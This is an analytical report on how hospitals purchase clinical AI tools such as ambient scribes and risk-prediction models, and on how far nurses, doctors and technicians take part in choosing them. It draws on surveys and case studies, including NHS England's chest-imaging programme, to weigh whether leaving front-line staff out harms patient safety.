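# Front-line staff and the purchase of clinical AI: why they are left out and what it costs patient safety

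## How hospitals acquire AI and who ends up using it

Clinical AI is software that uses patient data to produce a prediction, an interpretation or text for use in patients' care. Hospitals use two broad kinds. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or returning to hospital soon after going home. Generative AI produces new text. Its most common form in hospitals is the ambient scribe, which records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note.

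Front-line users are the nurses, doctors, technicians and others who use clinical AI tools while caring for patients. A manager who represents them on a committee is not a front-line user, even if they once worked on a ward. Procurement covers everything from stating the need for a tool, through choosing it and agreeing the contract, to renewing or withdrawing it. Executives, IT departments and purchasing staff usually run this process, in close contact with vendors. How often this leaves front-line users without a say is a separate question from whether it harms patients.

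Most US hospitals now use AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey on information technology and found that 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common uses were ambient scribes (73%) and predicting risks for inpatients (70%). About 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, and 33% used it to summarise charts for handovers between nurses, so it affects other staff as well as doctors.

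Much of this is recent. The electronic health record (EHR) is the software that holds patients' records, and much clinical AI reaches staff through it. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI working inside the EHR in 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%. (The 77% also counts tools that run outside the EHR, so setting it against 31.5% would exaggerate the growth.)

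The association sent its survey to chief executives and asked them to have the person who knew most about health IT fill it in. The percentages are therefore a decent guide to what hospitals have running, but not to how many nurses on a given ward use the tool or who chose it.

### Routes to the ward

The 2025 survey also covered where the tools come from. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR developer, 68% had models from third parties and 55% had built their own. Hospitals could report more than one source, and evidently many did. Among those with generative AI, 85% had third-party tools, 61% had tools from their EHR developer and 29% had built their own. These figures don't fully show how hospitals acquire the tools, since a third-party tool may come through an open competition or through a deal that head office signs for forty hospitals.

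In a competitive tender, a buyer sets out what it needs, suppliers bid and a panel scores the bids. In 2023, for example, NHS England, which leads the country's National Health Service, put £21 million into AI for chest scans at 66 hospital trusts, grouped in 12 regional networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of those networks. Suppliers first had to gain national approval by showing that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cyber security. Each network then set up a panel of radiologists, radiographers (the staff who take the scans), chest doctors and IT specialists. Some panels also included finance and purchasing staff. The panels received between four and nine bids. Members scored the bids separately and then chose a winner together.

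Front-line users helped to choose the AI, but some told the researchers that they didn't feel confident telling one bid from another. Each network's choice bound all its trusts, so a radiographer who was not on the panel got whatever the panel had picked. The process was also slower than planned. The programme had expected signed contracts by November 2023, but the three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024.

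The NHS buys ambient scribes differently. NHS England keeps a registry of self-certified suppliers, and each NHS body buys under its own rules.

A hospital group can instead sign one contract for all its sites. Seventy-one per cent of US hospitals belong to a multi-hospital system, and Richwine and colleagues found that membership was among the strongest predictors of having any AI. In 2024 the US group Kaiser Permanente made an ambient scribe from the company Abridge available across 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a 10-week pilot before the rollout, and Healthcare Dive reported that more than a thousand clinicians had assessed the tool beforehand. Use remained voluntary, which gave each doctor real power to refuse the scribe but not to choose the supplier.

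When senior leaders make these decisions, front-line staff may become involved late. Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding “shiny objects” and heeding “red flags”*, studied a US academic centre with about 1,200 beds on four campuses. About 20 people, including top executives, attended its IT committee meetings. When the centre adopted an ambient scribe, it started with about 30 clinicians who had many outpatients, then added one outpatient department at a time. It is unclear how typical this is, but in *Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (2024), a small survey of US research institutions, 22 of 36 respondents described decisions on generative AI as top-down.

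AI can also come with software that the hospital already has. The company Epic supplies the EHR to 42.3% of US acute-care hospitals, which hold 54.9% of the beds, as Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026), in *A problem of Epic proportion*, reported. In February 2026 Epic released a built-in scribe that drafts the note and queues up orders, according to Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026). Wachter, in *Damn it, they’re good*, described integration at the flip of a switch and prices that, in some cases, cover a bundle of AI tools. An administrator at a large health system told him that it would take an Epic tool worth a B over a rival's worth an A-minus. (Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, advises three firms that may compete with Epic.)

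This route differs from the others because it may involve no separate purchase. A hospital that pays for the EHR, or for the bundle, has in effect already bought the next function added to it. Nobody needs to write requirements or invite bids, and all that remains may be for someone in IT to change a setting. The steps that hospital rules require for a purchase, such as a budget request, a panel or a vendor demonstration, may never happen.

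There is a fair case for buying AI from the EHR developer. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who criticize Epic's dominance, acknowledge that hospitals report fewer integration problems with a single platform, and a nurse may well prefer a function on a familiar screen to a better one that needs another login. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with AI from their EHR developer reported about 2.5 more uses of AI, out of 16, than hospitals without it. That is an association, and the count doesn't measure whether users were satisfied.

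Finally, a hospital can build a tool itself. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 89 people, most of them at US health organisations. Interviewees favoured building when they could find no suitable product or doubted the one available, and they valued being able to see how the model worked. Richwine and colleagues suspect that many "self-developed" tools are really commercial models that hospitals have adapted, for example by writing prompts. Building is also getting easier. *The VIBE-HI framework* describes Agent Factory, a platform Epic announced in March 2026 that lets any member of a health system's staff set up AI agents without writing code. That could put a ward nurse in charge of making a tool, or it could just help an IT department produce more of them.

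Some clinicians bypass the hospital when they start using AI. England's national chief clinical information officer said that suppliers were approaching clinicians with free trials of ambient scribes, Digital Health reported in *NHS AI procurement must be more flexible, says national CCIO*. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* describes hospital doctors who also take up AI without institutional oversight. In these cases clinicians choose the tools themselves and the hospital may not have checked them at all, so user choice alone cannot be a sufficient safeguard.

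### Where front-line users could have a say

Staff could take part at eight points: when the hospital states the need, writes requirements, draws up a shortlist, tries a tool on a ward, signs the contract, rolls the tool out, monitors it and withdraws it.

Acquisition starts with a need, which usually comes from front-line workers or leaders. Kim and colleagues heard that at some organisations workers took daily frustrations to their leaders. At others, leaders chose the problem, often as an opportunity for growth, before anyone on the wards had raised it. Who chooses the problem matters because the people who do the extra work don't always benefit from it. A nurse might enter the data for a risk score that mainly saves time for a discharge team. Vendors also initiate purchases, sometimes through a senior clinician with whom they have a connection.

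Requirements specify what the tool must do, for whom and at what point in the shift. This is the natural stage to settle fit, meaning how well a tool matches the task, the staff's time and the surroundings where they use it. A ward nurse knows things that a software engineer probably does not, such as that the only free computer is at the far end of the corridor.

During shortlisting, members of the English panels complained of too much documentation, some of it too technical, and some networks responded by having each member score only the criteria that matched their expertise. In the United States, Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that business administrators who knew too little about patient care typically evaluated the algorithms.

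*Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists several forms of trial: vendor demonstrations, clinical scenarios written by the hospital, usability tests and on-site test deployments. Hospitals also run tools in shadow mode, where the software processes live cases but nobody acts on the results. This is a good way to check accuracy, but if staff never see the output, it can't show how well the tool fits their work. In the English programme, shadow mode came after the networks had made their choice.

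Nurses are not usually expected to negotiate contracts, but ward staff work for years under the terms, which can cover training, support, updates and what happens when a model's accuracy drifts. In *A buyer's guide to AI in health and care*, Joshi and Cushnan (2020) told NHS buyers to look into these matters during procurement and to plan for decommissioning from the start.

By rollout, staff can usually influence how colleagues use the tool but no longer whether the hospital has it. Most of the English networks trained "super users", clinicians who learn the tool and then teach others. Post-deployment monitoring follows, which means checking the tool's accuracy, use and effects in routine care. Front-line users can report problems they see at the bedside, such as a wrong summary or an alarm on a patient who is plainly well. They may also have reasons to want a tool removed. Glover and colleagues'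 academic centre dropped a second product, for communication between clinicians, after the vendor failed for two years to deliver promised functions. When a hospital switches on a function inside its EHR, rollout could be the first of the eight points at which ward staff hear about it.

The degree of participation varies too. Staff may only be informed of a decision, for example by an email with the launch date. They may be consulted, which means that someone asks for their views beforehand but is free to set them aside. They may test a candidate tool and report on it. Or they may help decide, through votes or scores, which tool the hospital adopts, or whether it adopts one.

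In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, clinicians in hospital trials of scribes said that they had too little time to assess the tools before decisions were made. They had tested the tools but could hardly be said to have chosen them. Joshi and Cushnan wanted end users "fully involved in every stage", but the phrase does not specify how much involvement they meant. Participatory procurement, in the stricter sense, is procurement in which front-line users help to set requirements, test candidate tools or decide between them. Emailing staff does not count, and consulting them counts only if it shapes what the hospital asks for.

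### Two claims and the terms they depend on

Testing the claim that hospitals leave front-line users out of AI purchasing requires counts of who took part, at which stage and to what degree. The answer may well differ by profession, since a hospital whose panel has two radiologists and no ward nurse can still report that clinicians were on it.

The claim that leaving out front-line staff harms patients is much harder to test. It assumes that a hospital that does not draw on what staff know will pick a tool that fits badly, that staff will then use it in unsafe ways, and that patients will be harmed as a result.

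A workaround is an informal departure from the intended procedure, made to get the work done. For example, a nurse whose hospital wants handovers done from an AI summary might keep a handwritten sheet because the summary tends to omit family concerns, and this may be safe.

Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond more slowly or less fully to alerts after receiving many that were false or useless. A nurse who has answered thirty deterioration alarms and found every patient stable may take longer to answer the next. The usual measure of the underlying problem is positive predictive value, the share of a tool's alerts that are correct. If 12 of 100 alerts are correct, the positive predictive value is 12%.

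Overriding an alert or recommendation means dismissing it without following it. A doctor might sensibly override a drug-interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Override rates therefore include both good judgement and missed danger, and someone has to review the cases to tell them apart.

Over-reliance, by contrast, means following a tool's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or other evidence would have shown the error. A radiologist over-relies if they open the AI result first, see no flag and pass a scan with a shadow they would have caught unaided. The English chest programme tried to prevent this by requiring staff to finish their own reading before they looked at the AI's.

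None of the four is itself a harm, and all of them can happen with a tool that users helped to choose. Staff can also choose poorly. At some English trusts, clinicians preferred suppliers they already knew, and Ramsay and colleagues thought independent scoring was important for reaching a choice that suited the whole network. Implementation science, the study of why tools and practices do or do not take hold in routine care, gives reasons to expect that involving staff helps. But it is hard to test this by comparing hospitals, because a hospital that can release nurses from the ward to test software probably also has more money for training and IT support, and either could account for safer use.

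## Surveys of who has a say

Nobody appears to have done a national count of who sat on the panels that chose hospitals' AI tools. The nearest substitutes are surveys of clinicians about how much influence they have, and one survey of hospitals about who is accountable for evaluating the tools. Most of the clinician surveys date from 2026, and most of their sponsors have some interest in the results.

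Elsevier, a scientific publisher that also sells decision-support products, surveyed 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries for its *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). According to Axios' *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors*, 692 nurses and 2,065 doctors responded in the winter of 2025–26. In the figure that gets the most attention, 41 per cent of the nurses said that organisational decision-making never or rarely represents their views adequately. Nineteen per cent of the doctors agreed that nurses lack adequate representation.

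The doctors were judging nurses' position, so the 19% is not the share of doctors who feel left out themselves. The 22-point gap suggests that many doctors don't see a problem that nurses report, which matters if the clinicians on a purchasing panel are mostly doctors.

Elsevier's own publications also word the finding differently. On the report's page, the question is about decisions in general, which for a nurse could mean shift patterns or staffing as easily as software. The press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), describes the same 41% as the share who say their views are rarely or never reflected in "AI decision-making". Axios kept the general wording, which is the safer reading. The figure is decent evidence that many nurses feel unheard at work, but weaker evidence about AI.

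In the same survey, 41% of nurses said they use AI for work, compared with 57% of doctors. This figure is easily confused with the 41% on representation, but the two are unrelated. About half of the nurses also told Elsevier that their employer was good at AI governance and at providing access to AI tools, so nurses can evidently feel unrepresented and still approve of how their employer handles AI.

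The 41% can't describe any one health system, because an even spread over the 118 countries would give only about six nurses from each. Elsevier also has a commercial interest in AI decision support, which it recommends, "embedded into care workflows", as the way to help nurses on the page for the nurses' edition of the report. That doesn't make the number wrong, but it may explain why a question about decisions in general became a headline about AI.

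### Questions about choosing the tools

The nursing website Nurse.org surveyed 2,090 nurses and nursing students in February and March 2026, and 60% of them were registered nurses, according to Advisory Board's *It's Nurses Week* (2026). Nurse.org's *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026) reports that 40% said nurses have no meaningful input into how their workplace selects and uses AI or automation tools, 19% said they do, and 41% weren't sure.

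The "not sure" group is as large as the group that said no. The obvious reason is that nurses who have never used an AI tool at work have little reason to know who chose it. Only 25% of respondents had used AI in their nursing work in the previous 30 days, and in intensive care only 15% had. But a nurse who had helped to choose a tool would be unlikely to answer "not sure", and the 19% presumably includes nurses who only know of a colleague who took part. The share of respondents with a meaningful say of their own is therefore probably below 19%.

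The question is flawed, though, because it combines selection and use. If a ward's nurses had no part in buying an AI scribe but decided among themselves when to switch it on, they could reasonably answer either way.

In the *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) from Incredible Health, a recruitment platform for nurses, only 8% of nurses said that front-line staff are always included in decisions about which AI tools to introduce, and one in five said that tools "just appear" with no plan or explanation. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, gives the sample as 2,240 US nurses. It reports the 8% as the share who said that front-line staff are involved in selecting tools, leaving out the word "always". This changes the meaning considerably, because a nurse whose hospital consulted front-line staff on most but not all tools could not accurately answer "always" and would be left out of the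 8%.

These samples disagree even on simpler matters. Incredible Health found that 44% of nurses used AI regularly, while Nurse.org found that only 25% had used it at work at all in the past month, even though regular use is the stricter measure. Incredible Health may have counted use outside work. If it didn't, the two companies reached rather different groups of nurses. Differences this large make the exact values of 8% and 40% unreliable, but in the surveys that ask nurses about choosing AI tools, only a minority report real or consistent involvement.

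Philips, which makes medical equipment, reported in *Building trust in healthcare AI* (2025) that 69% of healthcare professionals had been involved in developing new digital health technologies, a category that includes AI. The survey covered 1,900 professionals in 16 countries, according to AuntMinnie's *Philips outlines AI trust gaps in 10th edition of Future Health Index*. But staff who help develop a product don't necessarily have a say in buying one. A radiographer might comment on a manufacturer's prototype and still have no say when her hospital chooses between finished products.

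In the Philips survey, only 38% felt that these technologies were designed with their needs in mind. If this figure and the one for involvement cover the same people, at least 31% of the sample had been involved and still didn't feel that way. So either much of the involvement was slight, or taking part in development does less than its advocates hope to make the technologies meet staff needs.

### Wanting a say

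Other surveys measure how much clinicians want influence, so they are not evidence that clinicians lack it. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 521 US direct-care nurses online between 17 February and 17 March 2026, asking which actions would most help to ease their concerns about AI. McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* (2026) reports that 38% named nurse input into the design and optimisation of tools, which came sixth of eight items. Data security and evidence that AI improves quality and safety led with 54% each, followed by clear rules (49%), transparency about how AI reaches its decisions (42%) and training (39%).

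These nurses, then, were more likely to ask for proof that a tool works than for a nurse on the design team. That is a sensible preference, and an awkward one for anybody who treats participation as the main remedy. A hospital could meet the top two requests without consulting a single nurse. But the question was about design, and nothing on McKinsey's list concerned the purchase. (In the accompanying article, *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, McKinsey does advise employers to engage front-line staff in selecting tools as well as designing them.)

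Nurse input had ranked much higher two years earlier. McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation surveyed 7,200 nurses in March 2024, and McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery* reports that 73% named nursing input into design, ahead of evidence of effectiveness and clear guidelines at 69% each. The comparison can't show whether nurses have lost interest in being heard. All three items fell between the surveys, by 35 points for nurse input, 20 for guidelines and 15 for evidence, which suggests that part of the drop comes from a change in who answered or how McKinsey worded the question. The 2024 survey had a nursing body as co-sponsor and about fourteen times as many respondents. McKinsey also cautions that it did not intend the results to represent all nurses.

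Doctors also want a say. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of these, 55% preferred to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice and 30% wanted to be responsible for it. According to the association, the questionnaire included influence over technology decisions, but the published findings cover only what doctors would like. Only 24% of the respondents worked in hospitals, and 23% owned all or part of their practice, so some of them would be buying the AI themselves.

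There is very little survey evidence on pharmacists' say in buying AI. *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey by the Royal College of Pharmacy in Britain, which had 141 responses, 57% of them from hospital pharmacists. The reported results cover concerns, uses and training, but not who chooses the tools. The College warned that volunteers with a particular interest in AI, or worry about it, may be over-represented. None of these surveys reports technicians' answers separately. This matters because radiographers and laboratory staff work with some of the longest-established clinical AI and may have quite different experiences of procurement from ward nurses.

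### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association's annual IT survey, which is also the source of the adoption figures for 2025, asked hospitals for the first time in 2024 who in the hospital or health system was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Respondents could choose more than one answer. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers for the US health department.

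| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals using it, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Special committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee or other committee | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Seventy-four percent of the hospitals chose more than one answer, and IT staff were the least common choice. On paper, then, responsibility is shared rather than left to the IT department alone.

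Bedside staff are missing from the table because the association didn't offer them as an answer. A hospital where ward nurses review every alert model could report that only by ticking one of the committee options, the same box that a hospital with a committee of five executives would tick. Department leaders are also an ambiguous category, because some still see patients every week and would count as front-line users of their department's tools, while others have not worked a clinical shift for years.

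The chief information officer typically filled in the survey, and 51% of hospitals responded. Chief information officers should know which committees exist, but they are less well placed to know whether the nurse on the committee ever speaks, or whether anyone on the night shift has heard of it. Accountability for evaluation is also different from a say in the purchase. The question does not distinguish a committee that checks a model's accuracy after head office has signed the contract from one that could have refused the tool.

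The next round, the American Hospital Association's 2026 questionnaire, won't resolve this. Its accountability question now covers all AI models, with essentially the same list of answers, but there is no question about who selects the tools. The form does include clinicians as a possible obstacle, since hospitals without an EHR can tick "obtaining physician cooperation" or "obtaining other staff cooperation" among the challenges that have prevented them from using one.

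It can be true both that 66% of hospitals have a committee and that 40% of nurses see no meaningful input. If a hospital has 800 nurses and two of them sit on its AI committee and help to score the bids, that counts as participatory procurement, but the other 798 could truthfully say that nobody asked them. Nurses could also overestimate their say, if they feel well represented by a chief nurse who last used the ward software a decade ago. Feelings of exclusion are worth measuring because they may affect whether people use a tool at all, but they don't show who took part in the purchase. A better survey would take one named tool at a time and ask the purchasing team and the ward staff of the same hospital who wrote the requirements, who tested the tool and who voted.

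### From exclusion to harm

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, ran one of the oldest surveys and the one that comes closest to patient safety. The union gathered more than 2,300 responses from registered nurses and members between 18 January and 4 March 2024. It reported that 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half said their employer used software to score how ill patients were and predict how many hours of nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said the scores didn't match their own assessments. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement.

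That last figure describes a concrete loss of influence, and a nurse who had tried the software before the hospital bought it might well have spotted the problem. But the union was already campaigning against hospitals' use of AI, and it used the results to call for an immediate pause. The survey also doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right when they disagreed, because the union didn't compare their assessments with what happened to the patients. Its published results don't separate hospitals that consulted nurses from those that didn't.

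None of the other surveys links exclusion to harm either. Incredible Health reported that nurses involved in selecting tools tend to trust them and use them more, but nurses who already like AI may be the ones who volunteer to help choose it. Nurse.org found a similar link between use and trust, with 53% of nurses who used AI trusting it for patient care, against 12% of those who didn't. Even if involvement raises trust, that is only good for patients when the tool is reliable. A nurse who trusts a poor sepsis model because she helped to pick it may be slower to notice when it misses a patient.

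## Case studies of why front-line staff are left out

Surveys can show that nurses feel left out, but finding out why requires following particular purchases. Several research teams have done this by interviewing the people involved, reading tender papers and sitting in on meetings. Most of their interviewees had some part in the decision, so the studies give a better account of how a purchase works from the inside than of how it looks to a nurse who first hears of the tool at a training session.

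### The English chest-imaging programme

The fullest of these studies is the evaluation of NHS England's chest-imaging programme, in which regional panels chose AI for 66 hospital trusts. Ramsay and colleagues carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other events, and analysed 166 documents. Two networks didn't take part. One had joined late and the other had no spare capacity because of trouble with the rollout, so the worst experiences may be missing.

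Each panel scored bids against a written specification. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that quality counted for between 40% and 80% of the score, depending on the network, and price for between 20% and 50%. Some networks gave another 10% to "social value" or "cultural fit", which covered matters such as health inequalities and environmental sustainability. In most networks the winning supplier scored highest on quality. Some panels watched suppliers present their products, while others decided on documents alone. Panel members complained that the bids took little account of local IT systems, and a demonstration on those systems might have helped them choose.

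Radiologists and radiographers sat on these panels, so the programme helps explain why even invited staff struggled to take part, rather than why hospitals shut clinicians out.

One reason was workload. The programme set a fast timetable because chest services were under pressure, but that pressure also made the staff it needed hard to get hold of. A consultant radiologist described scoring bids over Christmas and into the new year, during junior doctors' strikes. Panels struggled to find times when everyone could attend consensus meetings. Angus Ramsay, who led the research, told Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) that clinical staff were already very busy and that finding time for selection was a challenge.

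Limited knowledge of AI caused a different problem, because a radiographer who can't tell two bids apart has little basis for voting on them. After the product was chosen, some staff finished training still unsure of themselves and wanting practice cases. Senior clinicians at some networks worried that AI might make decisions without them, and asked who would be accountable if it missed a disease. The training didn't address these questions, but Ramsay and colleagues thought that earlier and continuing engagement might have.

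The three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed their contracts four, six and ten months late. Unsuccessful bidders caused much of the delay. They sent every network queries, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges, and several network representatives had never dealt with anything like it. The networks also had no authority to sign on behalf of their trusts. Some chose a lead trust whose contract the others agreed to adopt, while elsewhere each trust did its own contracting. These arrangements added several weeks.

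Once the contract was signed, each trust had to connect the AI to its own imaging systems and get its own approvals for data protection and patient safety. Many trusts were unwilling or unable to process another trust's forms. Only some had a dedicated project manager, and elsewhere clinical staff did that job on top of their own. One reporting radiographer (a radiographer who also interprets scans) told Ramsay and colleagues that the team was "making it up as we're going along". In June 2025, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools. According to *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World, by July 2026 the AI was in everyday use across 64 trusts and supported one in three chest X-rays in England.

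The researchers interviewed 11 network leads, nine radiologists and five radiographers, chosen for their direct experience of the purchase. They acknowledged that they may have missed colleagues with less positive views. The evaluation provides strong evidence about the obstacles panel members faced, but little about the radiographers who were not invited.

### Two purchases at a US academic hospital

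Glover and colleagues compared two purchases at the US academic centre whose executives dominated its IT committee: the ambient scribe and the tool for communication between clinicians that the centre later dropped. The researchers interviewed eight clinicians and administrators, read the tender papers, sat in on three committee meetings and spoke to three top executives. They counted an implementation as successful if the hospital consistently delivered the technology as intended, on time and within budget, so a tool could count as a success even if the doctors who used it found it irritating.

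The centre wanted the scribe mainly to reduce the time clinicians spent writing notes after hours. It already used the vendor's dictation software, and it asked similar health systems what they thought of the scribe. The vendor answered its questions about generative AI, and the centre explained the risks and benefits to its clinicians. The centre wanted the communication tool to fill a more urgent gap, in online scheduling of on-call staff, and didn't want to wait for its EHR supplier to do so. It picked a leading company in the market. That company kept changing its project managers, even during selection, and couldn't reassure the centre about staffing. The tool lacked some functions and its connection to the EHR didn't work as advertised. The centre eventually settled for a partial solution that worked better with its EHR.

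The centre assessed every proposed project on the same criteria: a problem statement, the scope of the solution, strategic alignment, risks, EHR integration, a prioritisation score and a cost-benefit analysis. It also assessed the risks of each technology separately and asked for evidence of compliance. None of the criteria directly covered fit with bedside work or required anyone to find out whether a nurse on a busy shift would have time to use the tool. A project lead could raise the issue in the problem statement, and EHR integration touches on it, since a tool that opens inside the record saves a login.

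The communication tool failed because the vendor was short of stable staff and its product didn't integrate, not because the centre left out front-line staff. A panel of ward nurses might well have missed both problems. Glover and colleagues, two of whom are leaders at the centre, conclude that buyers should treat a vendor's evasive answers as a warning. The centre adopted a version of the "super user" for go-live, but chose people more for how well they understood the technology than for how often they used it. That may produce good trainers, but it is a poor way to find out what the average user will struggle with.

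### Causes with direct evidence

The clearest evidence on motive comes from CAIDX, an EU-funded project on AI in diagnosis. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including clinicians, managers, IT staff and developers. They found that hospitals often treated clinicians as a scarce resource whose time needed protecting, which sometimes led hospitals to exclude them from early development and procurement. Hospitals can therefore leave staff out for a considerate reason, such as keeping an emergency doctor with patients instead of in a two-hour vendor meeting. Interviewees also blamed weak clinical involvement for products that didn't meet everyday needs, so the time saved at the start may be outweighed by time lost later.

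Lack of time also affects who turns up. A company's managing director told the CAIDX researchers that when it invited doctors, it often got the head physician or someone in research, because they had time, rather than the people in the emergency room who would use the tool every day. Some clinicians also stay away by choice. A radiologist said that trying out a new application sometimes didn't seem worth the effort, because the price would rule it out anyway. In England, a consultant who led the work at one trust similarly described fitting it in on top of the day job. None of this shows how hospitals treat nurses' time, since the CAIDX findings on this point concern doctors. The formal analysis was also based on 16 interviews and group discussions from the German site, which the other teams then checked against their own.

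Reliance on technical and legal criteria is another documented cause, and it predates AI. For *How do health service professionals consider human factors*, researchers interviewed 20 people in the UK who were involved in or affected by the purchase of medical devices, chiefly infusion devices, which deliver drugs and fluids at a controlled rate. The process left room in principle to consider usability, but engineering standards drove the evaluation, and the assessment of local needs didn't allow for a serious look at how easy the devices were to use. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* reports more generally that buyers check thoroughly that a device performs its functions and that the price is acceptable, but usually ignore how people interact with it. *Prioritizing Patient Safety*, a study of infusion-pump purchasing in Spain, argues that public buyers can afford usability tests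 if they plan ahead.

AI gives buyers more technical questions to ask. Nair, Nygren and colleagues (2025), in *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare*, studied four AI systems that Swedish healthcare organisations had procured and were using: two for decision support, one for monitoring patients and one for clinical administration. They spent 15 hours interviewing 11 people who had worked on the projects, and combined the results with seven expert interviews and 30 published articles. Their list of checks for "fit" has eight additions specific to AI. Most concern the product, such as its certification, its data security, the data behind the model and the conditions for retraining it. One concerns compatibility with the organisation's processes, and it came from a published article rather than the four Swedish projects.

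The Swedish projects did collect users' views, since three of the four contributed to the advice that a local pilot should gather user feedback. But a pilot usually tests a product that has already been chosen. The link between criteria and exclusion is partly an inference, though a small one. If the scoring sheet covers encryption and liability, the hospital needs an IT architect and a lawyer to fill it in, and nobody notices that no nurse is involved. Criteria can also include usability. A clinician in the *AI Scribe Documentation Failures* study said that discussions during a hospital's scribe trial had covered it along with price, quality and compliance.

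Group-wide contracts, like those of the English networks, exclude most staff because the groups are so large, even if nobody opposes their participation. CommonSpirit Health, a US system with 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee for data and AI decisions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Even if every member came from a different hospital, 125 hospitals would have nobody on it. A committee with one seat per hospital would need 150 members and would still leave out nearly all the staff.

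Managers often fill the seats that do exist. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*, which includes interviews with 13 senior managers, describes such managers as the main people who budget for, initiate and oversee AI. In the survey that preceded the interviews, managers were the only professional group whose view of the barriers differed significantly from that of other roles. They differed on the cost of implementation, which gives reason to doubt that a manager can simply report what staff think. One English network accepted trusts only if they could name a local champion, ideally a consultant. Consultants see patients, but they can't speak for everybody in the department either. At one English site, the reporting radiographers were happy with a new set of codes for X-ray reports and began using them, but the radiologists disliked the wording and told them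 to stop.

Research on AI purchasing has the same weakness. *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* interviewed nurse managers as key decision-makers, but not front-line nurses, and warned that this might introduce a managerial bias. The Swedish interviewees were project leads, clinical champions, IT architects and similar staff. Most of what researchers know about exclusion therefore comes from people who were not excluded, and who may be inclined to blame a lack of time rather than a lack of interest in what staff think.

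### Causes that are only partly documented or plausible

AI that arrives inside existing software can skip the purchase at which staff might have had a say. In July 2026 about 50 health-system executives, academics and sponsors met in Los Angeles. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reported their view that intake committees see a clinical AI tool that comes in as a new product but miss the AI features that vendors switch on in products already under contract. The article's examples are finance and personnel software, not the EHR. For the EHR itself, the evidence is that buyers lean towards what they already have. Glover and colleagues advise hospitals to check whether the EHR can fill a gap before they approach outside vendors. That is sensible advice, but it also means that hospitals put fewer needs out to tender.

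Users may not realise that a step is missing. A radiologist in the CAIDX study assumed that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked" by someone responsible. No study has compared how often staff have a say in AI that comes with the EHR and in AI that the hospital buys separately, so bundling AI with the EHR is a credible reason for leaving staff out, but the size of its effect is unknown.

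It is also well documented that the daily burden of using a tool falls on people other than the buyer. At the Los Angeles meeting, one leader said that radiology tools that move urgent scans up the queue had each required training for doctors and new compliance work, and that the business case had included none of this cost. In England, the programme required trusts to supply detailed baseline data, and a network project manager said that collecting it had been "painful for every single trust". Goerss and colleagues also found that managers who initiated AI projects gave more prominence to efficiency and resource use, while clinicians who did so tended to focus on medical quality, safety and workload.

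It is unclear whether this split makes buyers leave staff out. None of the cases shows a buyer deciding against consultation because someone else would bear the consequences. An executive who never opens the tool has little personal reason to ask how many clicks it takes, but also has the most to learn from asking, and a cautious one would ask.

Confidentiality in tenders is a plausible reason for leaving out front-line staff, but none of the case studies reports that a hospital did so for this reason. Bids contain prices and technical details that suppliers want to keep from competitors, so a panel member can't normally show them to the ward for comment. The English programme gives buyers another reason for care, because a procurement lead who expects a legal challenge will want only a few people, all following the same scoring rules, to handle the bids. Confidentiality needn't exclude front-line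 staff, though, because a nurse on the panel can keep bids confidential as well as a finance officer can, and the hospital can ask the whole ward what it needs before any bids exist.

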